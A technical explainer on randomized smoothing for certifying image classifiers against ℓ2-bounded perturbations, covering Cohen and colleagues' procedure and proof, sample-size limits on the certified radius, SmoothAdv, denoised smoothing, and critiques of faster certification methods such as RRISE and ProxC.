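Certifying a smoothed classifier's prediction only requires counting the base classifier's answers on noisy copies of the input. Most of the computation therefore comes from running the model on those copies, and a stronger guarantee requires more of them.

### The procedure

Cohen and colleagues' method has four steps. The developer does steps 1 and 2 once. The operator does step 3 for every input and step 4 for every input that needs a guarantee.

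1. Choose the noise level σ. Noise with σ = 0.25 has a standard deviation of about 64 levels out of 255.
2. Train the base classifier on noisy images. The program adds fresh noise at the same σ each time an image comes up, and keeps the correct label.
3. Predict. Run n noisy copies of the input through the base classifier and count the answers. If the most frequent class leads the next one by more than chance would explain, return it. Otherwise abstain.
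4. Certify. Run 100 noisy copies to pick the leading class. Then run 100,000 fresh copies, count how many give that class, and calculate a lower bound on its true probability. If the bound is above one half, return the class and a certified radius. Otherwise abstain.

The noise is far larger than the attacks it protects against. On an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, noise at σ = 0.25 has an ℓ2 size of about 97, while the certificates at that noise level cover changes of less than 1. A network trained only on clean photographs classifies such noisy pictures poorly, which is why step 2 matters. Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) found in *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* that smoothing is not effective without it. The training noise should also match the noise added when the classifier is used. Cohen and colleagues found that a mismatch lowers certified accuracy,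 and that too little noise in training seems to do more harm than too much.

Training on noisy images takes 3F per image, the same as standard training, because drawing the noise takes almost no computation. The ImageNet base classifier, a ResNet-50, took about three days to train on four graphics cards.

The noise must be added before any rescaling of the image. Images are usually standardised before they reach the network, by subtracting the dataset's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which is about 0.2 on CIFAR-10. Noise with σ = 0.25 added after that step amounts to about 0.05 in pixel values, so a radius calculated with σ = 0.25 would be about five times too large. Cohen and colleagues avoid this by making standardisation the first layer of the network.

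### The certified radius

Suppose that, on noisy copies of an image x, the base classifier gives its most likely class with probability at least p_A and any other class with probability at most p_B. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every altered image x + δ whose change δ has an ℓ2 size below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and its inverse, Φ⁻¹, turns a probability back into z. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. Probabilities below 0.5 give negative values. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.8 and p_B = 0.15, the radius is 0.47. The theorem holds for any base classifier, including networks of any size or design.

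The proof for two classes, A and B, starts with the noisy copies of x, which form a round cloud centred on x. The base classifier assigns at least a share p_A of this cloud to A. When the attacker adds δ, the whole cloud moves by δ and keeps its shape. The smoothed classifier still predicts A if the base classifier assigns more than half of the moved cloud to A.

How much of its share A can lose depends on where the base classifier answers A, which nobody knows. Cohen and colleagues therefore look for the worst classifier that fits the known share. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests, that classifier answers A at the points whose probability density falls by the largest factor when the cloud moves. For two Gaussian clouds of the same shape, this factor depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, so the worst classifier has a flat boundary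 at right angles to δ and answers A on the side the cloud is leaving.

The boundary lies at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. Moving the cloud towards it by the size of δ leaves A with a share of

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

which stays above one half as long as δ is smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the boundary is 0.64 away, and a change of size 0.4 can reduce A's share to 68% at worst. With more than two classes, the same reasoning limits how much the runner-up can gain, and combining the two limits gives the formula for R.

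The formula gives the radius for the worst possible classifier, so it can greatly understate how robust a real one is. Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier whose smoothed prediction is the same for every input, even though the certified radius at one input can be made arbitrarily close to zero.

### What a finite sample can prove

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so step 4 uses the Clopper–Pearson lower bound, derived from the count. This bound exceeds the true probability in at most a fraction α of runs. Cohen and colleagues set α, the failure probability, to 0.001. An operator issuing a million certificates at that setting should expect up to 1,000 of them to be overstated.

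They then set p_B to 1 − p_A, as if all the remaining votes went to one other class, which simplifies the radius to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). In the example above, this lowers the radius from 0.47 to 0.42. The reduction is usually smaller because, in practice, most of the remaining votes go to one class.

The 100 copies used to pick the class cannot be reused in the estimate. The class that leads in a sample tends to lead partly by luck, so a bound computed from the same sample would be slightly too high. Picking the wrong class does little harm, because that class will usually fall short of a majority among the 100,000 fresh copies and the program will abstain.

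The number of copies puts a ceiling on the radius, even when all n copies give the same answer. If the true probability of that answer were p, the chance of n identical answers would be pⁿ. The lower bound is the value of p at which this chance equals α, so

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\alpha^{1/n}\right)$$

| Copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on p_A | Largest radius | With σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
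| 100 | 0.9333 | 1.50σ | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 0.95 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of noisy copies raises the largest certifiable radius by less than the one before. A radius of 5σ would take about 24 million copies. Increasing confidence takes far less extra computation than increasing the radius. With 100,000 copies, cutting the failure probability from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the largest radius only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ.

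Extra copies help less when the vote is not unanimous. If 99% of the copies agree, the certified radius is 1.35σ with 100 copies and 2.29σ with 100,000, close to the 2.33σ that an unlimited number would give.

### Predicting is much cheaper than certifying

On 2019 hardware, Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image with 100,000 copies, and 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image. At that speed, the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set would take one graphics card about 64 days, so they certified 500, or about 15 hours' work. Certification takes 100,100F per image, more than eleven times the 8,800F minimum for AutoAttack on an image that withstands it. Later methods need fewer copies.

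Prediction only has to identify the leading class, so it needs far fewer copies than certification. The table gives results on ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and a failure probability of 0.001. The time for 1,000 copies is scaled from the other two times.

| Copies | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% | about 1.5 |
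| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% | 15 |

Abstention becomes rarer with more copies because a small lead is less likely to be due to chance. If only two classes receive votes, the leading class needs 67% of the votes with 100 copies, but only about 51.7% with 10,000. Going from 100 copies to 10,000 multiplies the computation by 100 and raises accuracy by four percentage points. It also raises the share of wrong answers by seven points, because the smoothed classifier misclassifies most of the pictures that got no answer with 100 copies.

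Abstention is more common in certification than in prediction, even with 100,000 copies, because a certificate requires a majority of all votes, while a prediction requires only a clear lead. If the top class has 45% of the votes and the runner-up has 20%, the classifier returns a prediction but no certificate. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports certification abstention rates on CIFAR-10 for the models of Cohen and colleagues of 8.0% for the model with the best certified accuracy at radius 0.25 and 29.5% for the one that was best at radius 1.0.

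An operator can save a great deal of computation by certifying a test set once, before deployment, and only predicting after that. This still gives some protection, because the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same if an attacker changes a picture by less than its certified radius. A prediction from 100 noisy copies will then return that answer or abstain, except with probability 0.001.

However, without a radius for each prediction, the operator no longer knows which answers the guarantee covers. A certified accuracy of 49% on the test set means that about half of the pictures in use are protected, provided they resemble those in the test set. Certifying each incoming picture avoids both problems. If its radius is 0.5 and an attacker has changed it by less than that, the answer is the same as for the unaltered original.

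An attacker can also force abstentions while staying within the certified radius. With σ = 0.25, a picture with p_A = 0.99 has a radius of 0.58. By the formula in the proof, a change of size 0.5 can reduce the leading class's share to 63%. The program would then abstain about 78% of the time with 100 copies, but almost never with 1,000. Tests on clean pictures can therefore make 100 copies look sufficient when they are not. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which the leading class keeps a comfortable margin.

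### Accuracy and the choice of σ

The table gives the certified accuracy that Cohen and colleagues measured on ImageNet at several ℓ2 radii. At this image size, an attacker limited to a radius of 0.5 can change every pixel value by a third of an intensity level.

| σ | Clean accuracy | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
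| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

The zeros arise because using 100,000 copies limits the radius that can be certified. The limit is 0.95 at σ = 0.25 and 1.91 at σ = 0.50, however robust the classifier is. More noise raises the limit but obscures more of the picture. A developer who wants any guarantee at radius 3.0 has to accept 44% clean accuracy and can certify only 12% of pictures at that radius. On CIFAR-10, raising σ from 0.12 to 1.00 cut clean accuracy from 83% to 47%.

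These ImageNet figures were measured on 500 images, so the sampling error is about four percentage points either way at radius 0.5. The 0.1% failure probability of each certificate matters much less. It would produce at most 0.5 false certificates on average across the 500 images, and Cohen and colleagues found that correcting for it made almost no difference.

Part of the accuracy loss comes from the vote itself. Gao and colleagues prove that smoothing can make errors unavoidable on a task that a classifier could otherwise learn perfectly. In a simple example, class A occupies an interval of width 2 on a line and class B occupies everything else. Adding noise with σ = 1 to the point at the centre of the interval leaves it inside 68% of the time, so A wins the vote. With σ = 2 the figure falls to 38%, and the smoothed classifier predicts B, although the base classifier is right everywhere.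 They also prove that, beyond a certain noise level, a model trained on noisy images may be unable to fit all the labels in its training set.

Larger images tolerate more noise. Averaging each two-by-two block of pixels halves the noise, so doubling an image's width and height allows twice the σ with the same accuracy and twice the certified radius. The larger radius still covers only the same uniform change in brightness, because a given shift applied to every value has twice the ℓ2 size when the image has four times as many values.

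### Adding adversarial training

Noise training prepares the network for random changes. Salman and colleagues also prepare it for chosen ones, with a method they call SmoothAdv. It attacks the smoothed classifier during training by looking for the change δ, within an ℓ2 budget ε, that maximises

$$-\log\!\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_y(x+\delta+\eta_i)\Big)$$

Here η₁ to η_m are random draws of noise, and p_y is the probability the network gives the correct label. The program then trains the network on the attacked image with the same noise draws added.

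The formula averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm. If the program averaged each copy's loss instead, a few copies with very low probabilities could dominate the sum, and the attack would target those copies rather than the overall vote. Salman and colleagues report that this difference matters a great deal in practice. They also found that ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier gives noticeably lower certified accuracy than SmoothAdv.

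With T attack steps and m noise draws, a training step takes m(2T + 3)F. On ImageNet, Salman and colleagues used one draw and one or two attack steps, so each training step took 5F or 7F, compared with 3F for noise training. Their ImageNet runs took between two and six days on four V100 graphics cards, depending on whether they added the attack. On CIFAR-10 they used up to ten attack steps and up to eight draws. Combining ten attack steps with eight draws takes 184F, or 61 times as much as noise training. More draws tended to give higher certified accuracy. These training choices don't change the number of copies that prediction and certification need.

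On ImageNet, SmoothAdv raised certified accuracy from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5 and from 9% to 17% at radius 3.5. The gains on CIFAR-10 were larger:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only (Cohen and colleagues) | 61% | 43% | 22% | 13% | 7% |
| SmoothAdv | 73% | 58% | 38% | 29% | 18% |
| SmoothAdv with pretraining and extra unlabelled images | 81% | 63% | 37% | 29% | 18% |

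Each figure comes from the best model for that radius, so no single model achieves a whole row. Salman and colleagues also chose these from hundreds of trained models using test results, which somewhat inflates SmoothAdv's figures. Its consistent lead of ten points or more is too large for this selection to explain.

A larger attack budget lowers accuracy at small radii and raises it at large radii, much as a larger σ does. For example, noise training at σ = 0.50 gave 65% clean accuracy and 23% certified accuracy at radius 1.0. Adding a two-step attack with a budget of 0.25 raised certified accuracy to 30% and lowered clean accuracy only to 64%. With a budget of 2.0, certified accuracy rose to 35% but clean accuracy fell to 47%.

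### Why average certified radius can mislead

A training method can raise certified accuracy at one radius and lower it at another, which makes methods hard to rank. Many papers therefore report the average certified radius (ACR), the mean certified radius over the test set with misclassified images counted as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, argue that researchers should stop using it. They examined ten methods from leading conferences whose developers claimed record results with customised models, and seven of the claims were based on ACR alone.

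Their simplest example has two equally common classes and σ = 1. One classifier gives every image the same label, so it gets half of them wrong. The other classifies every image correctly, with 90% of the votes from its noisy copies. With 100 copies per image, the useful classifier has the higher ACR, 0.756 compared with 0.750. With 200 copies, the useless one leads by 0.913 to 0.909, and its lead grows with more copies. At 100,000 copies it reaches about 1.9, while the useful classifier can never exceed 1.28.

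This happens because the radius grows steeply as p_A approaches 1. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds as much to the average as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one, and raising it from 0.1 to 0.4 on a hard image adds nothing.

Sun and colleagues found that, compared with plain noise training, the methods they tested gave higher votes on images that were already easy and lower votes on hard ones. They then modified noise training to discard hard images, repeat easy ones more often and choose the most damaging noise for them. These changes produced a record ACR on CIFAR-10, although the method sacrifices performance on hard images. A face recognition system trained this way would never learn to recognise certain people.

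They recommend reporting the full distribution of p_A over the test set, because readers can use it to calculate certified accuracy at any radius and for any number of copies. Individual certified accuracies can also be compared safely if they use the same radius, σ and number of copies.

### Putting a denoiser before an ordinary classifier

The theorem holds for any base classifier, so the base can also be a denoising network that cleans up the noisy copy, followed by a standard classifier that labels the result. Hadi Salman and others proposed this in 2020 as denoised smoothing. It lets the owner of an existing classifier obtain certificates without retraining it.

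Diffusion models are very good denoisers. These image generators learn to remove noise at many strengths, so one model can work for a range of σ values. In 2022, a team led by Nicholas Carlini combined a public diffusion model with a public classifier, without further training, and reported 71% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5, compared with 56% for SmoothAdv. Part of the gain probably comes from the classifier, since the newer approach can use much stronger ones than a ResNet-50. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), for instance, uses a BEiT-large model with 88.6% accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) still describes diffusion denoisers as the state of the art and builds its base classifiers with them.

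More careful denoising does not always help. A diffusion model can remove the noise in one step or in many, but in some methods each extra step adds new randomness. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* points out that this makes the answers more variable. Taking the majority answer from five denoising runs for each noisy copy reduces this variation. Doing so raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy.

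The denoiser also introduces errors that are absent from the clean photographs used to train the classifier. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier on the most damaging of these errors. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, this raised certified accuracy at radius 1.25 from 89.8% for the best earlier method to 92.0%. With this method, denoised smoothing loses one advantage, because the developer must retrain the classifier.

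Using public models avoids most of the training computation but increases the computation for every query, because each noisy copy has to pass through both the denoiser and the classifier. If one denoising step takes 4F, where F is the computation for one pass through the classifier, a prediction from 100 copies takes 500F instead of 100F, and a certificate from 100,000 copies takes 500,000F.

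## Reducing the run-time cost of certification

A certificate from 100,000 noisy copies takes 100,100F, and the operator has to repeat that computation for every new input. Some faster methods use fewer copies and keep the guarantee for each input. Others replace most or all of the copies with an estimate, so the guarantee depends on an approximation or holds only on average over many inputs.

### Sampling only as much as each input needs

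Often the operator only needs to know whether a prediction holds within one fixed radius, and for many inputs a few noisy copies are enough to show that. For example, with σ = 0.5, the formula R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A) gives a radius of 0.14 when the leading class has 61.0% of the votes. If its true share were no higher than that, the probability of 14 copies all voting for it would be less than 0.001, so 14 unanimous copies are enough to certify the radius with 99.9% confidence. An image with a true share of 63% needs nearly 6,000 copies because its share is so close to the 61% threshold.

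Chen and colleagues in 2022 and Seferis and colleagues in 2024 therefore let the number of copies depend on the input. One way is to estimate the vote from a small pilot sample and use a rule to set the number of copies from that estimate. Voracek's 2024 method instead keeps sampling until the estimate is good enough.

Stopping early can invalidate the bound. If an operator checks it after every batch and stops as soon as it is high enough, each check is another chance for a lucky sample to make the bound too high. Dividing the failure probability evenly among ten planned checks corrects for this, but raises the number of unanimous copies needed from 14 to 19. Voracek uses confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold at every sample size at once, so the operator can stop at any point.

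Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, tested their own versions of both approaches, with at most 10,000 copies and a tolerance of 1%. On CIFAR-10, the pilot-sample version averaged 5,883 copies per image and the early-stopping version 7,281. Across four image datasets, the savings ranged from 25% to 45%, with almost no change in certified accuracy at radius zero. However, the early-stopping version applies an ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound wherever it stops, so its true failure probability can exceed the stated one.

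Seferis, Kollias and Cheng advertise a hundredfold gain in the title of their 2024 paper, but the saving depends on how much of the certified radius the operator will give up. When the top class gets 90% of the votes, cutting the noisy copies of an image from 100,000 to 1,000 lowers the radius from about 1.26σ to 1.11σ. That 12% loss is too large for an operator who will accept only 1%.

### Reusing votes from a similar model

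Developers often modify a model after certifying it, for example by storing its weights at lower precision. Ugare and colleagues showed in 2024 how to reuse information from the original model when certifying the modified one.

Once a model has been certified, certifying a modified version takes fewer noisy copies because similar models rarely disagree. Suppose the original model gives class A on at least 95% of noisy copies, and the two models disagree on at most 0.7% of them. The modified model must then give A on at least 94.3%. If the models agree on all of 1,000 sampled copies, their disagreement rate is below 0.7% with 99.9% confidence. Measuring a 95% share directly to the same precision would take nearly 10,000 copies. The result depends on both bounds being correct, so their failure probabilities must be added. The saving shrinks if the modification changes many answers.

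### Laplace-Bridged Smoothing

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, calculate approximately how noise would affect the network's output instead of running it on noisy copies. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the network once on the input. Record the features φ(x), which are the values entering the last layer, and the score for each class.
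2. Approximate the features of a noisy copy by φ(x + ε) ≈ φ(x) + Jε, where ε is the noise and J holds the derivative of each feature with respect to each pixel value. Under this approximation, Gaussian noise on the pixels becomes Gaussian noise on the class scores, with a mean μ and covariance Σ that the program can calculate. The covariance also includes uncertainty about the last layer's weights.
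3. Convert that Gaussian into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of class probabilities that add up to 1. This conversion is the "Laplace bridge".
4. Draw many sets of probabilities from the Dirichlet distribution and count how often the leading class comes out highest. Then apply the Clopper–Pearson bound and the radius formula as usual.

For K classes, the bridge sets the parameters of the Dirichlet distribution to

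$$\alpha_k = \frac{K - 2 + m\,e^{\mu_k}}{K\,\Sigma_{kk}}$$

Here μ_k and Σ_kk are the mean and variance of the score for class k, and m is the average of exp(−μ) over all K classes.

More noise raises the variances Σ_kk and lowers every α_k, which spreads the draws out and makes the leading class win less often.

Each draw in step 4 produces K numbers without a pass through the network. Lin and colleagues report that certification took nearly ten times less computation on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On two small computers, the Jetson Orin Nano and the Raspberry Pi 4, it ran up to 494 times faster. These devices gain more because they cannot process many noisy copies in parallel.

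The speed-up is more convincing than the guarantee. The Clopper–Pearson bound accounts for sampling error in the Dirichlet draws, but not for the difference between the Dirichlet distribution and the network's actual votes, which more draws would not reduce. The approximation in step 2 assumes small noise, yet at σ = 0.25 the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 norm of about 14. Step 3 also ignores correlations between the class scores.

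Lin and colleagues offer a theoretical justification for the certificates, but their results give reason for doubt. They report higher certified accuracy than ordinary smoothing, without training the network on noisy images. For a given network and σ, sampling 100,000 noisy copies of an image measures the vote almost exactly, so a valid method can certify a much larger radius only when the vote is nearly unanimous and the number of copies limits the radius. Lin and colleagues also show that networks trained on clean images do badly under sampled smoothing, because noise changes their answers. If the new method certifies many more inputs for such a network, some of its certificates are probably wrong about the network's real votes. An operator should compare its radii with fully sampled ones on a few hundred inputs before relying on the method.

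### RRISE

In RRISE, Park and colleagues run 10,000 noisy copies of each training image through the base classifier and record each class's share of the votes. They then train a second network, called the surrogate, to predict those shares from the clean image in a single pass. The surrogate starts as a copy of the base classifier, and training changes only its last layer.

Because the surrogate can overestimate the leading class's share, a calibration step finds a safety margin c. On held-out images, the program compares the surrogate's highest probability, q_A, with a sampled lower bound for the same class. It sets c so that the overestimate exceeds c on no more than a chosen fraction of images. At run time, the radius is

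$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q_A - c)$$

and the program certifies nothing if q_A − c is one half or less. With σ = 0.25, q_A = 0.95 and c = 0.10, for example, the radius is 0.26.

The table compares RRISE with full sampling. Break-even is the number of queries after which RRISE, including its preparation, has used less computation than full sampling.

| Dataset | Training images | Certified accuracy, 10,000 copies | Certified accuracy, RRISE | Break-even |
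|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 60,000 | 87.63% | 87.44% | 60,012 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 70.88% | 70.26% | 50,010 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 34.75% | 33.91% | 50,009 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 100,000 | 27.98% | 27.43% | 100,022 |

The preparation starts to save computation overall after about as many queries as there are training images, because it amounts to sampling each of those images once. For ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images, that would be after roughly 1.3 million queries. Park and colleagues count an update on a batch of 512 images as three passes, but counting every image would add only about 4% on CIFAR-10.

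Their break-even points against the adaptive methods are less clear. On CIFAR-10, they report about 210,000 queries for the pilot-sample version and 180,000 for early stopping, but their own formula, which divides the preparation cost by the passes saved per query, gives about 85,000 and 69,000.

RRISE's certified accuracy at radius zero is within 0.84 percentage points of full sampling's on all four datasets, but this is an easy test because sampling needs few copies at that radius (500 copies gave 70.98% on CIFAR-10). Both methods also had a failure level of 25%, compared with the usual 0.1%. Stricter calibration increases c and shrinks the radii, and 1,000 calibration images are too few for a failure level as low as 0.1%.

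The two methods may also certify different images despite their similar totals. Park and colleagues tested an earlier surrogate, by Bhardwaj and colleagues, with the same calibration. On CIFAR-10 it reached 72.79%, about two points more than full sampling. At radius zero, a correct certificate requires the true class to have most of the votes, so those extra two points must be almost entirely false certificates, which the 25% failure level permits.

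### ProxC

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace the certificate with a low-compute yes-or-no test at a fixed radius, called ProxC. The program chooses a label by majority vote over 50 noisy copies of the input, then approves it if the network's score for that label on one more noisy copy exceeds a threshold. This takes 51 forward passes (51F).

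To set the threshold, the operator runs the full certificate once on a few hundred clean, unlabelled inputs. If an input passes, no attack within the radius can change the smoothed classifier's answer, so approval is safe. If it fails, the test might approve an answer that an attack has changed, which is a false approval. The program picks the lowest threshold at which the test approves few enough of the inputs that failed. For a tolerance of 5%, a radius of 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the limit on clean inputs is 2.7%, or nine approvals among 400 calibration inputs. The limit is lower than the tolerance to allow for what an attacker can do.

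The table gives results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with that tolerance and σ. The last column counts every approved image that failed full certification, although some of these may still be stable.

| Radius | Certified with 2,000 copies | Approved by ProxC | Possible false approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 78.79% | 72.88% | 4.17% |
| 0.14 | 70.06% | 56.11% | 2.29% |
| 0.25 | 64.91% | 46.29% | 1.25% |
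| 0.50 | 54.65% | 29.01% | 0.26% |
| 0.75 | 45.54% | none | none |

At radius 0.14, ProxC needs 51 passes instead of 2,000 but approves 56.11% of images instead of 70.06%. Counting only correctly labelled images, the figures are 48.53% and 56.08%. It approves nothing at radius 0.75 because the limit on clean inputs falls to 0.08%. Meeting that limit takes about 1,200 calibration inputs, but Zargarbashi and colleagues used 200 to 500. A version that runs 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration input approves 38.9% of images at radius 0.75 for a vision transformer with a denoiser.

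Preparing ProxC takes little computation. Fully certifying 400 inputs takes about 800,000F, which the operator recovers after about 410 queries.

Inputs that the test rejects can go on to the full certificate. This raises the certified share to 72.35% and the average to 829 passes, while full sampling takes 2.4 times as many. The extra 2.29 points over full sampling are exactly the possible false approvals. The average of 829 comes from a run in which the test approved about 60% of images. At the 56.11% approval rate in the table, it would be about 907.

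The saving over sampling looks smaller if the operator uses sampling to answer the same yes-or-no question. At radius 0.14, 50 fresh copies are enough for a certificate with a failure probability of 0.001 if 42 of them agree. In the table, 54.65% of images have a certificate at radius 0.50, which requires more than 84% of the votes. Most of these images would pass the 50-copy test. About 100 passes per image, including 50 to choose the label, should therefore certify around half of the images and keep the guarantee for each input. Zargarbashi and colleagues argue that sampled smoothing cannot work with so few copies. Their argument is more convincing at larger radii, where the vote has to be closer to unanimous.

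Networks designed to limit how fast their output can change as the input changes can also be certified in one pass, without smoothing. Zargarbashi and colleagues cite one such network, LipNeXt, which has 41.2% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.14 and provides a guarantee for each input.

### A guarantee for each input and a guarantee on average

A sampled certificate with a failure probability of 0.001 gives the same assurance for every input, including one an attacker has chosen, because the only randomness is in the noise, which the operator draws. Failures also tend to be small. With 10,000 noisy copies and a 90% vote, the estimated vote share is typically off by about 0.3 percentage points.

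An average guarantee also depends on which inputs arrive. Suppose an attacker alters all 10,000 pictures that an operator checks with ProxC at a tolerance of 5%. On average, the test will falsely approve no more than 500, but these could all be pictures of the same kind. If 1,000 show deer, the test could falsely approve half of them without violating the guarantee.

Zargarbashi and colleagues found that errors were uneven. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.12, the full certificate rejected 5.95% of the images that ProxC approved overall, but about 12% for cats and deer and 3.8% for ships. Errors were also much more common among images that scored just above the threshold. A separate threshold for each class would reduce the imbalance between classes but needs more calibration inputs.

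The guarantee also holds on average over possible calibration sets, but an operator has only one. In the same experiment, where the limit was 2.97%, calibration sets of 100 images gave an average error rate of 2.91% with a standard deviation of 1.68 points. With 5,000 images, the standard deviation fell to 0.34 points.

RRISE's 25% failure level is also an average of this kind. With 1,000 calibration images, the margin c is the 752nd smallest overestimate, so up to 248 images can have larger overestimates, with no limit on their size. Sampling at a 25% failure level is much safer, because a bound that fails is still close to the true value.

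### When the submitted input is already altered

A sampled certificate protects an altered input as well as a clean one, because it doesn't depend on where the input came from. RRISE loses this protection because its calibration applies to images drawn at random from the same source as the calibration set, and an attacker can search for an image on which the surrogate is badly wrong. The surrogate is an ordinary network that takes the image without added noise, so an attacker who knows its weights can run PGD on it, at about 2F per step, to try to raise its probability for a wrong class to 0.95. If this succeeds, the program in the earlier example reports a radius of 0.26 for the wrong label, whatever the real vote.

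Certifying the clean image beforehand does not solve the problem, because that certificate shows only that the smoothed classifier keeps its answer on nearby images. The operator returns the surrogate's answer, which may change. Park and colleagues recognise that the guarantee can fail when the inputs change and suggest monitoring or recalibration, but an attacker can adapt to a new margin. RRISE is therefore better suited to inputs that no attacker has touched, such as a test set that a developer wants to audit.

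ProxC's guarantee does cover altered inputs. A false approval requires the attack to change the answer, which is possible only if the clean original would have failed the full certificate. That depends on the original alone, and the originals do come from the same source as the calibration inputs. The attacker can still make approval more likely, but the noise in the extra copy limits by how much. By the same reasoning as in the proof of the certified radius, a change of size 0.14 at σ = 0.5 can raise an approval probability of 2.7% to at most

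$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.027) + \frac{0.14}{0.5}\right) \approx 0.05$$

The same limit holds for the average over all inputs because the curve relating the two probabilities is concave. This is why calibration aims for 2.7%. Zargarbashi and colleagues also attacked CIFAR-10 images with a version of PGD designed for smoothed classifiers. At radius 0.12, ProxC approved 44.88% of the attacked images, with a false-approval rate of 0.69%.

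The guarantee assumes that the attacker does not choose the original images, so someone who submits only altered deer can exceed the 5%. It also covers only a single submission. ProxC draws fresh noise each time, so an altered image with a 5% chance of false approval has a 92% chance of being approved at least once in 50 submissions. The operator therefore has to limit repeated submissions.

A gap remains because the proof relies on the smoothed classifier's exact answer, while the program takes its label from only 50 copies. An attack within the radius can leave the correct class with barely more than half the votes, and 50 copies may then give the wrong label. The calibration counts such an image as safe because its clean original passed the full certificate.

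## Which attacks a smoothing certificate covers

A sampled certificate holds against every method of attack, but only for changes within the certified radius, which is measured in the ℓ2 norm. Real attackers may face a different limit, or no limit on the size of the change. The value of a certificate therefore depends on how well an ℓ2 ball describes the changes an attacker can make to the input.

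### Why Gaussian noise certifies an ℓ2 ball

Cohen and colleagues proved two theorems. The first gives the certified radius R, and the second shows that the same information can't certify a larger one. Suppose the operator knows only that the base classifier gives its leading class with probability at least p_A and any other class with probability at most p_B, where p_A + p_B ≤ 1. Then for every change δ with an ℓ2 size above R, some base classifier fits those probabilities, but its smoothed version gives a different answer at x + δ. This is the worst-case classifier from the proof of the radius, which has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. The operator can therefore certify exactly the changes within an ℓ2 ball of radius R.

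The certified region is an ℓ2 ball because Gaussian noise with the same σ for every pixel value is the same in all directions, so only the ℓ2 length of a change matters. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, explain the guarantee in more general terms. The majority answer stays the same as long as the noise distributions around the original and altered inputs are close enough, given the margin of the vote. The type of noise determines which kinds of change keep those distributions close. A developer who picks Gaussian noise has therefore chosen an ℓ2 threat model, even if the written threat model describes another attacker.

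The second theorem doesn't mean that attacks just outside the ball succeed against a particular network. They do if the base classifier is linear, because R is then the true distance to its boundary. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) cites Cohen and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, where the probability of finding an adversarial example was 17% within 1.5R and 53% within 2R. Many predictions stay the same under attacks well beyond the radius, but nobody can tell in advance which ones will.

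### Converting a radius to other norms

To cover an ℓ∞ budget of ε on an image with d values, an ℓ2 certificate's radius must be at least ε√d, because that is the ℓ2 size of a change that moves every value by ε. The table gives this radius for several budgets.

| Attacker's budget | Radius needed, CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072) | Radius needed, ImageNet (d = 150,528) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 1/255 | 0.22 | 1.52 |
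| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 0.87 | 6.09 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 1.74 | 12.17 |
| ℓ1, 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ℓ0, ten values | 3.16 | 3.16 |

On CIFAR-10, few images have a certified radius of at least 1.74. SmoothAdv, which combines smoothing with adversarial training, reached 29% certified accuracy at radius 1.5 and 18% at radius 2.0. The best adversarially trained network from 2024 kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The SmoothAdv figures are proven lower limits and the AutoAttack figure is an upper limit, so they aren't directly comparable, but a developer who needs a proof at this ℓ∞ budget has to give up a lot of accuracy.

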